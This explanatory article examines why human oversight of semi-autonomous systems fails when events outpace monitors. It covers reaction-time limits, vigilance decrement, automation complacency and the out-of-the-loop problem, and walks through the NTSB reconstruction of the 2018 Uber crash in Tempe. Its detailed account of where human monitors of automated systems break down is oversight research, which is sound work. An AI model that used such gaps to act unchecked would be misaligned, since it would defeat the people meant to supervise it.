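# When situations change faster than a human monitor can follow: oversight failure in semi-autonomous systems

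## What a human monitor is asked to do, and when there is too little time

A semi-autonomous system acts by itself for part of the time, or for part of the task, while a person remains responsible for supervising it. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways, airliners on autopilot, chemical plants under computer control, some weapons, and software agents that do office work. The human monitor is the person who watches the system and whom its designers expect to step in when something goes wrong. This may be a driver, a pilot, a control-room operator, a remote assistant or a reviewer at a screen. Oversight can fail because the monitor is careless or poorly trained, or because the situation changes faster than even a careful, well-trained person can notice the change, understand it and act.

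Designers keep a person in the system for several reasons. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, noted that some modes of operation cost more to automate than the product justifies, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. People can also improvise. Human-factors specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, yet most of their usual remedies depend on it, according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025). But automation changes the person's job as well as taking over parts of it, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

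### The monitor's role

A monitor may have to approve each action before the machine takes it. Under European law, an organisation that uses a remote biometric system to identify someone may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In other systems, the monitor watches while the machine acts, with the power to stop it or take over, as the driver of a self-steering car does. A monitor may also learn afterwards what the machine did. Magical's *Human intervention and review*, a help page from a seller of software agents, describes a setting in which the agent acts at once and a person reviews the logged decisions within hours or a day. It suggests using this setting if catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough.

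How much time a human monitor has depends on the job. When a machine needs approval to act, it waits for the approver, but the situation around it may keep changing. Someone watching the machine, ready to stop it, has only as long as the event allows. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning is in time only if the damage is still reversible.

The EU AI Act, in a provision reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting dates at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 lists what the monitor must be able to do, including overriding an output and stopping the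 system in a safe state, but does not specify how much time the monitor should have to do it.

The usual terms for cars come from the engineering body SAE International, whose standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here.

- At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continuously.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but a "fallback-ready user" must be able to take over when it asks.
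- At Level 4 the system also handles the fallback (what happens when it can no longer continue) within a defined domain, and needs no such person there.

A level describes the role that the design assigns to each party, whatever the parties actually do. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. She still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes guidance in which the US road-safety regulator acknowledges that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job may look identical to the average driver, even though the driver must watch the road all the time at Level 2 and need not at Level 3.

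### Context, and the ways it changes

Much of a monitor's job is to judge context, meaning the facts about a situation that determine which response is right. Context is distinct from raw readings such as speeds, distances, temperatures and camera images. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, sort control actions by whether the situation requires them, permits them or rules them out. Steering into the next lane takes the same movement of the wheel whether the lane is empty or a faster car is coming up from behind, but it is harmless in the first case and could cause a crash in the second.

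Situations can change in three ways, and each asks something different of the monitor.

The readings can change, as when a car ahead brakes hard and the gap shrinks. The right response follows from the numbers by a rule everyone already knows, so a sensor and a computer can often handle it. A person mostly has trouble responding fast enough.

The regime can change, meaning that the usual rules for responding to readings stop working. A power cut can turn off all the traffic lights in a district, as one did in parts of San Francisco in December 2025. A single dark signal is a familiar fault with a familiar remedy, but when they are all dark, traffic no longer follows its usual patterns and drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first at each junction. A monitor may see every reading correctly and still take some time to realize that the ordinary rules no longer apply.

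Finally, what the rules or purposes require can change while the physical scene barely does. A soldier who was a lawful target a moment ago puts up his hands. His position, uniform and heat signature have not changed, but the law now forbids attacking him. A machine that tracks only position and heat cannot detect the surrender, and a person watching through a poor video link may not be able to see it either.

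The changes that most need human judgement, those in regime and in purpose, are also the ones a person cannot assess at a glance, which is awkward for any plan that keeps that judgement in reserve.

### The time condition

Oversight by intervention works only when the following holds:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + link delay ≤ time available

The left-hand side is the time required, including link delay. This delay is zero for a driver in the car, but a remote supervisor must wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to travel back. The right-hand side is the time available, which runs from the first sign that intervention is needed to the last moment at which it can still work. Anything that might help oversight shortens the time required, lengthens the time available, or removes the person from the calculation.

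Take a car at 110 km/h. It covers about 30.6 metres every second, so a hazard that first becomes visible at 200 metres leaves about 6.5 seconds before the car reaches it. That sounds comfortable. But 6.5 seconds is the time to impact, and the last useful moment comes earlier if the driver means to stop. For a speed v, a sighting distance d and a braking deceleration a, the time left before braking must begin is

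d/v − v/(2a)

With hard braking on a dry road, at say 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 2.2 seconds, and the driver has roughly 4.4 seconds to notice the hazard, understand it, decide what to do and reach the pedal. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, she has about 2.7 seconds. If a bend hides the hazard until it is 100 metres away, she has about 1.1 seconds on the dry road. An alert driver with her foot near the brake might manage that, but someone who must first take the car back from automation spends seconds on the takeover alone. If the person in charge is in a remote centre, the car travels another 15 metres during a half-second link delay.

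(A swerve can begin later than a stop, so steering may still work when braking no longer does. It also needs more context: the driver has to know what is in the next lane.)

The time a monitor needs and the time available both vary from one occasion to the next, and comparing averages can hide this. Suppose a monitor usually needs three seconds to respond but needs six on one occasion in ten, and hazards always leave four. The monitor's average response time is under four seconds, but the response still comes too late one time in ten. The slow responses are also unlikely to be spread at random, because unfamiliar events take longer to understand than routine ones, and the designers kept a person in the system to handle the unfamiliar events.

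### What noticing and understanding consist of

The first part of the time required goes to gaining what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley distinguished three levels of it, and Inagaki and Sheridan trace a different failure to the lack of each. Level 1 is perceiving the critical factors in the environment, and a distracted driver who lacks it may not notice that any action is needed. Level 2 is understanding what those factors mean for the person's goal. Someone who perceives the facts but misjudges them may choose an unsuitable action. Level 3 is foreseeing what will happen soon. Without it, a person may know what to do but fail to do it at the right moment.

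Foresight affects the time condition because it lets a monitor begin to understand a change before it happens. A driver who sees a lorry closing on a slow van and expects it to pull out has done most of her understanding before the lorry pulls out, so she needs little time once it does. A monitor who looks up only when an alarm sounds has to go through all three levels in the time that remains.

Inagaki and Sheridan note that a person who understands the situation perfectly may still fail to act if there is too little time, and that it may then be unwise to blame that person merely because the system gave them full authority. In practice, people tend to blame them anyway. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them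 responsible for the result. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same complaint about Level 2 cars, whose drivers are legally and morally responsible but lack the information, training and control they would need to meet that responsibility.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge explains why automation makes it harder to meet the time condition by choosing able people and training them well. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate, which are the rare and hard cases. Automation also takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice.

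Bainbridge described how operators lose several kinds of skill when they monitor a plant instead of running it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like the novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall more easily what they use often. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would have no such experience.

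Operators who only monitor also lose knowledge of the plant's current state. She argued that operators keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already worked out, rather than raw data, and that these take time to build up. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

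Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, some of which complicate it. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation does not always leave the person worse placed, and its effect depends on how much else there is to do.

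Her advice about time has fewer qualifications. A system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop, so a person or a machine has to stabilise them. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When failures are somewhat faster, thoroughly practised responses may give the operator more time. Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, which she thought possible in a pressurised-water reactor, require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

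More recent proposals often assign the human role by risk instead. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) surveys the idea of "meaningful human control", which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. One definition it reports requires that people can make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". Yet the paper's own scheme assigns roles only by the stakes. Software may decide routine matters alone, people supervise moderate-risk tasks, and a person makes the final decision in high-risk ones, such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons. High-stakes decisions often have short deadlines. When they do, reserving the decision for a person protects people only if that person can make it in the seconds available.

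## How fast a person can take in a changing situation

Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists have measured how quickly people can follow events, choose a response and move on to the next one. Most of their subjects were alert and trying hard, whereas attention fades over a long watch. The figures below are therefore close to the best a human monitor can do.

### Sharing out looks between instruments

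A person's eyes can rest on only one place at a time. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems*, argued that operators therefore have to divide their attention in sequence among their sources of information. He used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to work out how often they need to look at each source. Under the theorem, reconstructing a fluctuating signal from separate readings requires at least two readings for every cycle of its fastest component. The frequency of that component is the signal's bandwidth, W, so an operator needs to look at the instrument showing the signal at least 2W times a second.

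Looks take time, and they all have to fit into the time there is. If a look at the first display lasts t₁ seconds, a look at the second t₂, and so on, the monitor can keep up only when

2W₁t₁ + 2W₂t₂ + … ≤ 1

A person monitoring five displays, each with a 0.2 Hz signal, needs to look at each one 0.4 times a second. Across all five, that is two looks a second. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, looking takes up 80% of the person's time. That leaves only 20% to spare, so the person falls behind once the signals speed up by more than a quarter. If the signals double in speed, the task needs 160% of the person's time, which is impossible.

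Senders tested the model on five undergraduates, who watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) gives the line that fitted his results as 0.05 + 2.44W looks a second, with a correlation of 0.98, which is close to the predicted 2W. He then tested five high-school students with six dials. The relation was again almost perfectly linear, but the line was now 0.18 + 0.61W. On that line, the students looked at the fastest dial (0.48 Hz) about 0.47 times a second, compared with a predicted 0.96, and at the slowest (0.03 Hz) about 0.20 times, compared with a predicted 0.06. The bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both set-ups, so a faster set of signals can't explain the difference. Senders suspected overload, and thought that people forget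 where a slow pointer was and go back to check. He also pointed out that someone who reads a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks a second, though that doesn't explain why the results for six dials should differ from those for four.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line. The students pressed the key within half a second of only about half the crossings, and of 31% on the slowest dial. Some of the failures were early or late presses rather than unseen crossings. Senders had trained his participants for at least ten hours and these students had 20 seconds of practice, so the similar result suggests that people go by what the pointers are doing and don't need to learn how fast each dial usually moves. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer near its limit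 as at one 45 degrees away, and fast movement also drew their eyes. Senders had anticipated this. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* lists three models from his thesis, including a conditional one in which the next look depends on what the dials show. A later replication, *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), concluded that a dial's bandwidth and its visual prominence both affect where people look.

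The slope of the line also depended on the layout of the dials. It rose to 1.00W when the fastest dials were in the middle of the display, and was 0.44W when they were in the corners, the arrangement that demanded the most eye movement.

The 2W rule is a poor description of how people look at six dials. It is also too strict for many monitoring jobs, because it sets how often a person must look to reconstruct the whole signal, and a monitor may only need to know when the signal nears a limit. The time budget still applies, since every look at one display takes time away from the others. The experiments also suggest that people look at what moves, so they can easily miss a reading that drifts slowly towards its limit.

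### Choosing a response, and the delay to a second signal

Seeing a change is only the beginning, because the monitor still has to choose what to do about it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of how fast people process information, describe the classic experiments. In 1952 Hick had people respond to lamps that flashed in random order, with a different movement for each lamp, and varied the number of lamps from two to ten. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of that number. Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measured the choices in bits and found a straight line. The Hick–Hyman law, for N equally likely alternatives, is

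reaction time = a + b log₂N

Here a is the part of the response time that doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, and b is the extra time for each bit of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each doubling of the number of equally likely alternatives adds the same delay. The law also covers alternatives that are not equally likely. *Interactive Inference* (2025), in a review of such laws, gives Shannon's definition, by which a message of probability P carries −log₂P bits. Less likely messages therefore carry more information and take longer to respond to.

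Zheng and Meister put the rate in these experiments at about 5 bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. Other experimental designs gave rates from a few bits a second to ten, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds a bit. Going from two alternatives to eight adds two bits, which takes another 0.4 seconds at 0.2 seconds a bit. The car in the earlier example travels 12 metres in that time. The slope depends on the task. Long practice flattens it, and so does a natural match between signal and response, such as a key right beside each lamp.

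When a second signal arrives while a person is still dealing with the first, the response to the second is delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two signals at once but can select only one response at a time. Suppose a person is busy selecting a response to the first signal until 0.4 seconds after it appears. A second signal appears 0.1 seconds after the first and takes 0.1 seconds to perceive. The person has perceived it by 0.2 seconds but can't start selecting a response until 0.4, so the second response comes 0.2 seconds late. In laboratory tasks with simple signals, the delay can reach a few hundred milliseconds.

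That is short, but in a fast-changing situation the second signal may be the one that shows the first response to be wrong. A driver sees the car ahead brake and decides to swerve, and then a motorcycle appears in the next lane. She is slowest to respond to the motorcycle at exactly the moment she is committing herself to the swerve. (When several machines ask for attention at once, the waits become queues.)

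### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this measures the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. The measure includes only differences that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, uses typing as an example. Pressing a different key changes the text and so counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

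Typing is also the main example in the original review. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. To check whether finger speed was the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a record holder who memorized his in 5.5 seconds took in 11.8 bits a second. These competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that movement isn't the bottleneck. In memory contests, people took in long strings of binary digits at 4.9 bits a second and the order of a pack of cards at about 18.

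Some of the rates in Zheng and Meister's own survey are much higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. These rates depend heavily on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites the same 39 bits a second for speech sounds and an estimate of about 13 for words. Zheng and Meister consider the higher figure too high because it still includes much of the redundancy in language. Object recognition reached 30 to 50 bits a second in a 1950s experiment in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most could name two. To convert this result to bits, the experimenter had to assume that people were choosing from about a thousand nouns. Even so, a person monitoring a system may take in more from one glance than the sustained rate suggests.

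Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the survey's estimate ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the argument as it applies to conscious tasks, and judging an unfamiliar situation is mostly conscious.

Zheng and Meister argue that people's impression of taking in far more than this when they look at a scene is an illusion. The eye's resolution for detail and colour drops sharply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but people don't notice because they can look at any spot and find the detail there. Someone facing a wall of screens could easily have the same false sense of seeing everything. More screens or sharper video would not help them take in more, because the limit comes after the light-sensitive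 cells used for daytime vision, which can already send about 1.6 billion bits a second from one eye.

A bit rate can show that a task is too fast for a person, but not that it is slow enough. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of a thousand equally likely faults, so at ten bits per second an operator might, on the arithmetic alone, diagnose a plant in one second. That estimate is unrealistic because the experiments gave people a fixed set of answers and a clear test of which was right, while an operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to work out what the possibilities are.

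### Holding an unstable process steady

Some processes settle down if nobody touches them and others run away. A hot tank cools towards room temperature, whereas a stick balanced upright on a hand falls, and the further it leans the faster it goes. For the runaway kind, control theorists have proved a minimum rate of information, the data-rate theorem. If a small error grows by a factor of eʳᵗ in t seconds, a controller can keep it within bounds only when information arrives faster than

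r / ln 2 bits a second

Suppose a person balancing a stick knows its state only to within some small range. Two nearly identical leans move apart as the stick falls, so the range doubles every (ln 2)/r seconds, where r is the exponential rate at which they separate. One bit of information, such as "it is in the left half of the range", halves the range. The person therefore needs at least one bit for each doubling. With less, the uncertainty grows without limit, and eventually the person can't tell which way to push.

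In the simplest model of a stick, all the mass sits at the top of a weightless rod of length l. Then r = √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a stick 1 metre long, the uncertainty doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and holding it up takes about 4.5 bits a second. At 10 centimetres, it doubles about every 0.07 seconds, and holding the stick up takes about 14 bits a second. These figures are for a stick that can fall only to the left or right, and one that can fall in any direction needs twice as much. For a stick that falls only left or right, the requirement reaches the estimate of 10 bits a second at a length of about 20 centimetres. That is only a rough guide to the shortest stick a person can balance, because balancing draws heavily on the kind of bodily control that Sauerbrei said the estimate had left out.

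Reaction delay sets a separate limit, because information can arrive at a high enough rate but still too late. If the hand responds 0.2 seconds after the eye, the lean of a 1-metre stick nearly doubles before the hand moves, and that of a 10-centimetre stick grows sevenfold. A controller that responds only to the lean and its rate of change as they were τ seconds ago cannot balance a stick shorter than gτ²/2, however many bits it receives. This minimum length is about 20 centimetres for a delay of 0.2 seconds, and 2.4 metres if a communication link adds another half second.

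Most human monitors don't stabilise the system while the automation is working, because the automation does it. When the automation fails, they have to supply the missing information, often without preparation. They have the several minutes that Bainbridge wanted for a manual shutdown only where errors grow slowly or not at all.

### What experts save by anticipating

An experienced pilot or firefighter might say that they don't read every dial at a fixed rate or run through a list of alternatives. Gary Klein, a psychologist who interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s, found that they seldom compared options. In his account, which he called recognition-primed decision, the commander recognises the situation as a familiar type and so knows which cues to watch, what should happen next and what course of action usually works. The commander imagines carrying out that action and, if they foresee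 no problems, does it. Otherwise, they adapt the plan or consider the next one that comes to mind.

If this is right, a monitor's difficulty depends on how much of the incoming data is unexpected. Driving on a motorway at 110 km/h exposes the eye to an enormous amount of data, but a practised driver could have predicted nearly all of it. Typing again provides some evidence. Zheng and Meister report that expert typists slow down sharply when copying random characters, even though the keys and fingers are the same. A random choice among 26 letters carries 4.7 bits, so at 10 bits a second a typist would manage only about two keystrokes a second, compared with ten for English. Speakers also slow down for words that are hard to predict from context.

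Expertise can help a human monitor cope with a flood of data, but only while the expert's predictions hold. Suppose eight things might happen next at a junction. A novice thinks them equally likely, so whatever happens carries 3 bits of information. An expert gives the usual event a 90% chance, so it carries only 0.15 bits for her when it happens. If the situation changes and an event she had put at one in a thousand occurs, it carries 10 bits for her but still 3 for the novice. At Hyman's rate of 5 bits a second, the expert is more than half a second faster than the novice on the usual event but 1.4 seconds slower on the unexpected one. These times are only illustrative, since Hick's experiments with lamps tested no more than ten alternatives. But the calculation does show that confident expectations speed up a person's response to ordinary events and slow it down for events they had thought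 very unlikely.

People have the most trouble keeping up in the period before they realise that a situation has begun to follow a different pattern. In the San Francisco power cut, a driver who took the first dark signal for an isolated fault would have been surprised again at the next junction. Once she understood that the whole district had lost power, she could begin to predict what other drivers would do. An expert may also be slow to recognise such a change, because each odd reading taken alone can look like a familiar fault.

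Expertise can also shorten that interval. Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was hosing what seemed to be a kitchen fire at the back of a house. The flames did not respond to the water as they should have, and the living room was too hot for such a quiet fire. The lieutenant had no explanation, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in the basement. A novice might have stayed, without a firm idea of how a kitchen fire should behave. The lieutenant had learned that at real fires, and Bainbridge expected such knowledge to fade in people who only monitor.

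He was also lucky to have a safe response available. He could order his men out of the house without knowing what was wrong. A driver at 110 km/h who senses that something is wrong, but not what, may have no equally safe option.

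## Why the monitor is already behind when the change comes

After an hour of watching without touching anything, a monitor is less likely to notice a change and takes longer to understand one they do notice. The time they need to respond has therefore increased before any hazard appears.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines missed more echoes as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test to study the problem and published his results in 1948. For two hours, subjects watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step, and the subject had to press a key. Although the double steps were as easy to see at the end as at the start, subjects missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and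 about 26% in the second. The figure barely rose after that.

In a 2018 study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, volunteers sat in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards that the car might not handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and responded more slowly to those they did detect, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also rated the job as demanding and stressful, which goes against the idea that monitors lose attention because they have too little to do. Holding attention on something that rarely needs it seems to be hard work, so telling people to concentrate may not help for long.

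Both experiments gave people far more to detect than a good automated system would. Mackworth's subjects had 24 signals an hour, whereas the driver of a self-steering car may go months without a serious one. On the other hand, a driver has more at stake than a laboratory volunteer.

### Complacency

Mackworth's subjects had no machine to rely on. Automation that nearly always works gives the monitor a reason to check less often, and the resulting lapse is called complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with volunteers who flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system handled the engines. The volunteers missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected failures well when watching the engines was their only task. In a 2010 review of this and later studies, Parasuraman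 and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, mostly when other tasks competed for attention, and concluded that simple practice did not cure it.

Better automation can make human monitoring worse, because people are poorer at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarised the research on this in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

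Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a monitor who rarely looks at a reliable system may be dividing attention sensibly rather than showing the fault of character that "complacency" implies. They added that even someone who looks as often as they ideally should will miss some failures. Suppose a car needs help once every 30,000 km and its owner drives 15,000 km a year. On average she drives for two years before the car needs her help, and until then her experience suggests that looking away is safe.

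### Watching is not the same as doing

An attentive monitor may still understand less than someone who is doing the job. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which people chose between routes, sometimes with a computerised adviser. They compared five arrangements, ranging from the person deciding unaided to the computer deciding alone. In the three between, the computer made recommendations, acted only with the person's consent, or acted unless the person vetoed its choice.

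When the adviser failed and people had to decide for themselves, those who had worked under full automation took longer than those who had worked by hand. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Full automation had left people's knowledge of the basic facts largely intact but weakened their understanding of what those facts meant, which is the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the shift from making decisions to watching a computer make them.

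This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform more slowly and less well when they resume a task that automation has been doing. Bainbridge had described it in plant operators. The experiment suggests that people spend much of the delay understanding the situation, so a louder alarm would not remove it.

If taking no part in decisions weakens people's understanding, they should cope worse with a failure the more the machine has been doing. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this by pooling 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced people's workload while it worked, but it worsened their situation awareness and their performance when it failed. The harm was most likely when the automation chose the action as well as gathering and analysing information. A designer who accepted this result might let the machine do the analysis and leave the choice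 to the person.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern holds in real workplaces. They varied the degree of automation for licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails.

The disagreement is partly about which people and jobs the evidence covers. The pooled experiments came largely from laboratories, where people with little training did simplified tasks and the experimenters could make the automation fail when they chose. Nuclear operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the same room, and many plant faults develop over minutes. Results from these operators are a good reason not to apply a law drawn from laboratory experiments to every control room. They are less reassuring about cars,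 since a driver usually supervises alone, has had no special training and may have only seconds to respond.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

A driver who keeps her eyes on the road may still fail to respond to something directly in front of her. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After following another vehicle for half an hour, the drivers saw it change lanes and reveal either a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path.

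The researchers explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders during the drive kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

These drivers had noticed the object, so the failure came after perception. Victor and colleagues attribute it to the drivers having come to expect that the car would act, so that they did not understand that they needed to. The 28% may not carry over to public roads, because drivers on a test track might assume that nobody would let them come to harm, and a rubbish bag is not much of a threat. But the result shows that a person can have her eyes on the hazard and her hands on the wheel without supervising the car in any useful sense.

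This mistake is easy to make because a driver supervising automation has to judge not only whether the car needs to brake, as she would in an ordinary car, but also whether it is about to brake by itself. For a while she can't tell from the lack of braking whether the automation has failed, because even a working system would not have started to brake yet.

The later a car's automation normally brakes, the less time the driver has to notice that it has failed to brake and to step in. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, automation that normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would begin about 67 metres away. A driver braking as hard as a good dry road allows, at about 9 metres per second squared, can start as late as 22 metres away. If she waits to see what the car does, she therefore has 45 metres, or about 2.2 seconds, to notice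 that it hasn't braked and to brake herself. If the automation normally brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it begins only 40 metres away, which leaves her 0.9 seconds.

She can avoid the wait by taking over early, whether or not the car would have coped. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 26 safety drivers in experimental self-driving cars who had learned to steer or brake in anticipation because they could not count on the system. The researchers also point out that such workarounds can hide a system's faults from its makers and regulators.

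### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, was travelling at about 72 km/h. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

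NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted | Operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car has just left a long bend |
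| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Car detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Operator looks up |
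| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alarm sounds, car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software failed to work out what she was and therefore what she would do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to expect them.

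The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any emergency that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The pause gave the system time to check that the hazard was real, since a false alarm could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. It also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. If a collision was still avoidable after the pause, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to respond.

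Uber relied on the operator, Vasquez, to act in situations the car could not handle. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel just before it. That was not a slow response to an unexpected pedestrian, but when she looked up, the car was about 18 metres away and would have needed about 20 metres to stop under full braking.

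The investigators thought an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and Herzberg was entering the next lane. They calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. That figure looks cautious, because they appear to have subtracted the whole stopping time from the time to impact. A car covers its stopping distance more slowly while braking than it would at full speed, so working from the distances gives about 2.6 seconds.

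Either figure is enough for an ordinary driver who sees someone in the road. Someone supervising the car might have needed longer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and operators told investigators they routinely met people crossing the road outside crosswalks. Uber expected an operator to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. An operator who followed that rule would have had to watch Herzberg walk towards the car's lane and wait to see whether the car would respond.

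Vasquez was not watching, however, and the crash illustrates complacency better than it illustrates the wait. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet operators used to log events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. A television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip.

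The NTSB described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash cannot establish that, since people also use phones in cars they drive themselves. Still, someone who was steering seems unlikely to look down for 26.5 seconds at a time. Other operators also broke the rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them in occasional checks of its in-car video and dismissed half. It usually checked only after someone had reported a possible offence, so it probably missed others.

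The company had also removed safeguards that might have compensated for an inattentive operator. Until the autumn of 2017 it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes, but it then gave both jobs to one person. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated its emergency braking on 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

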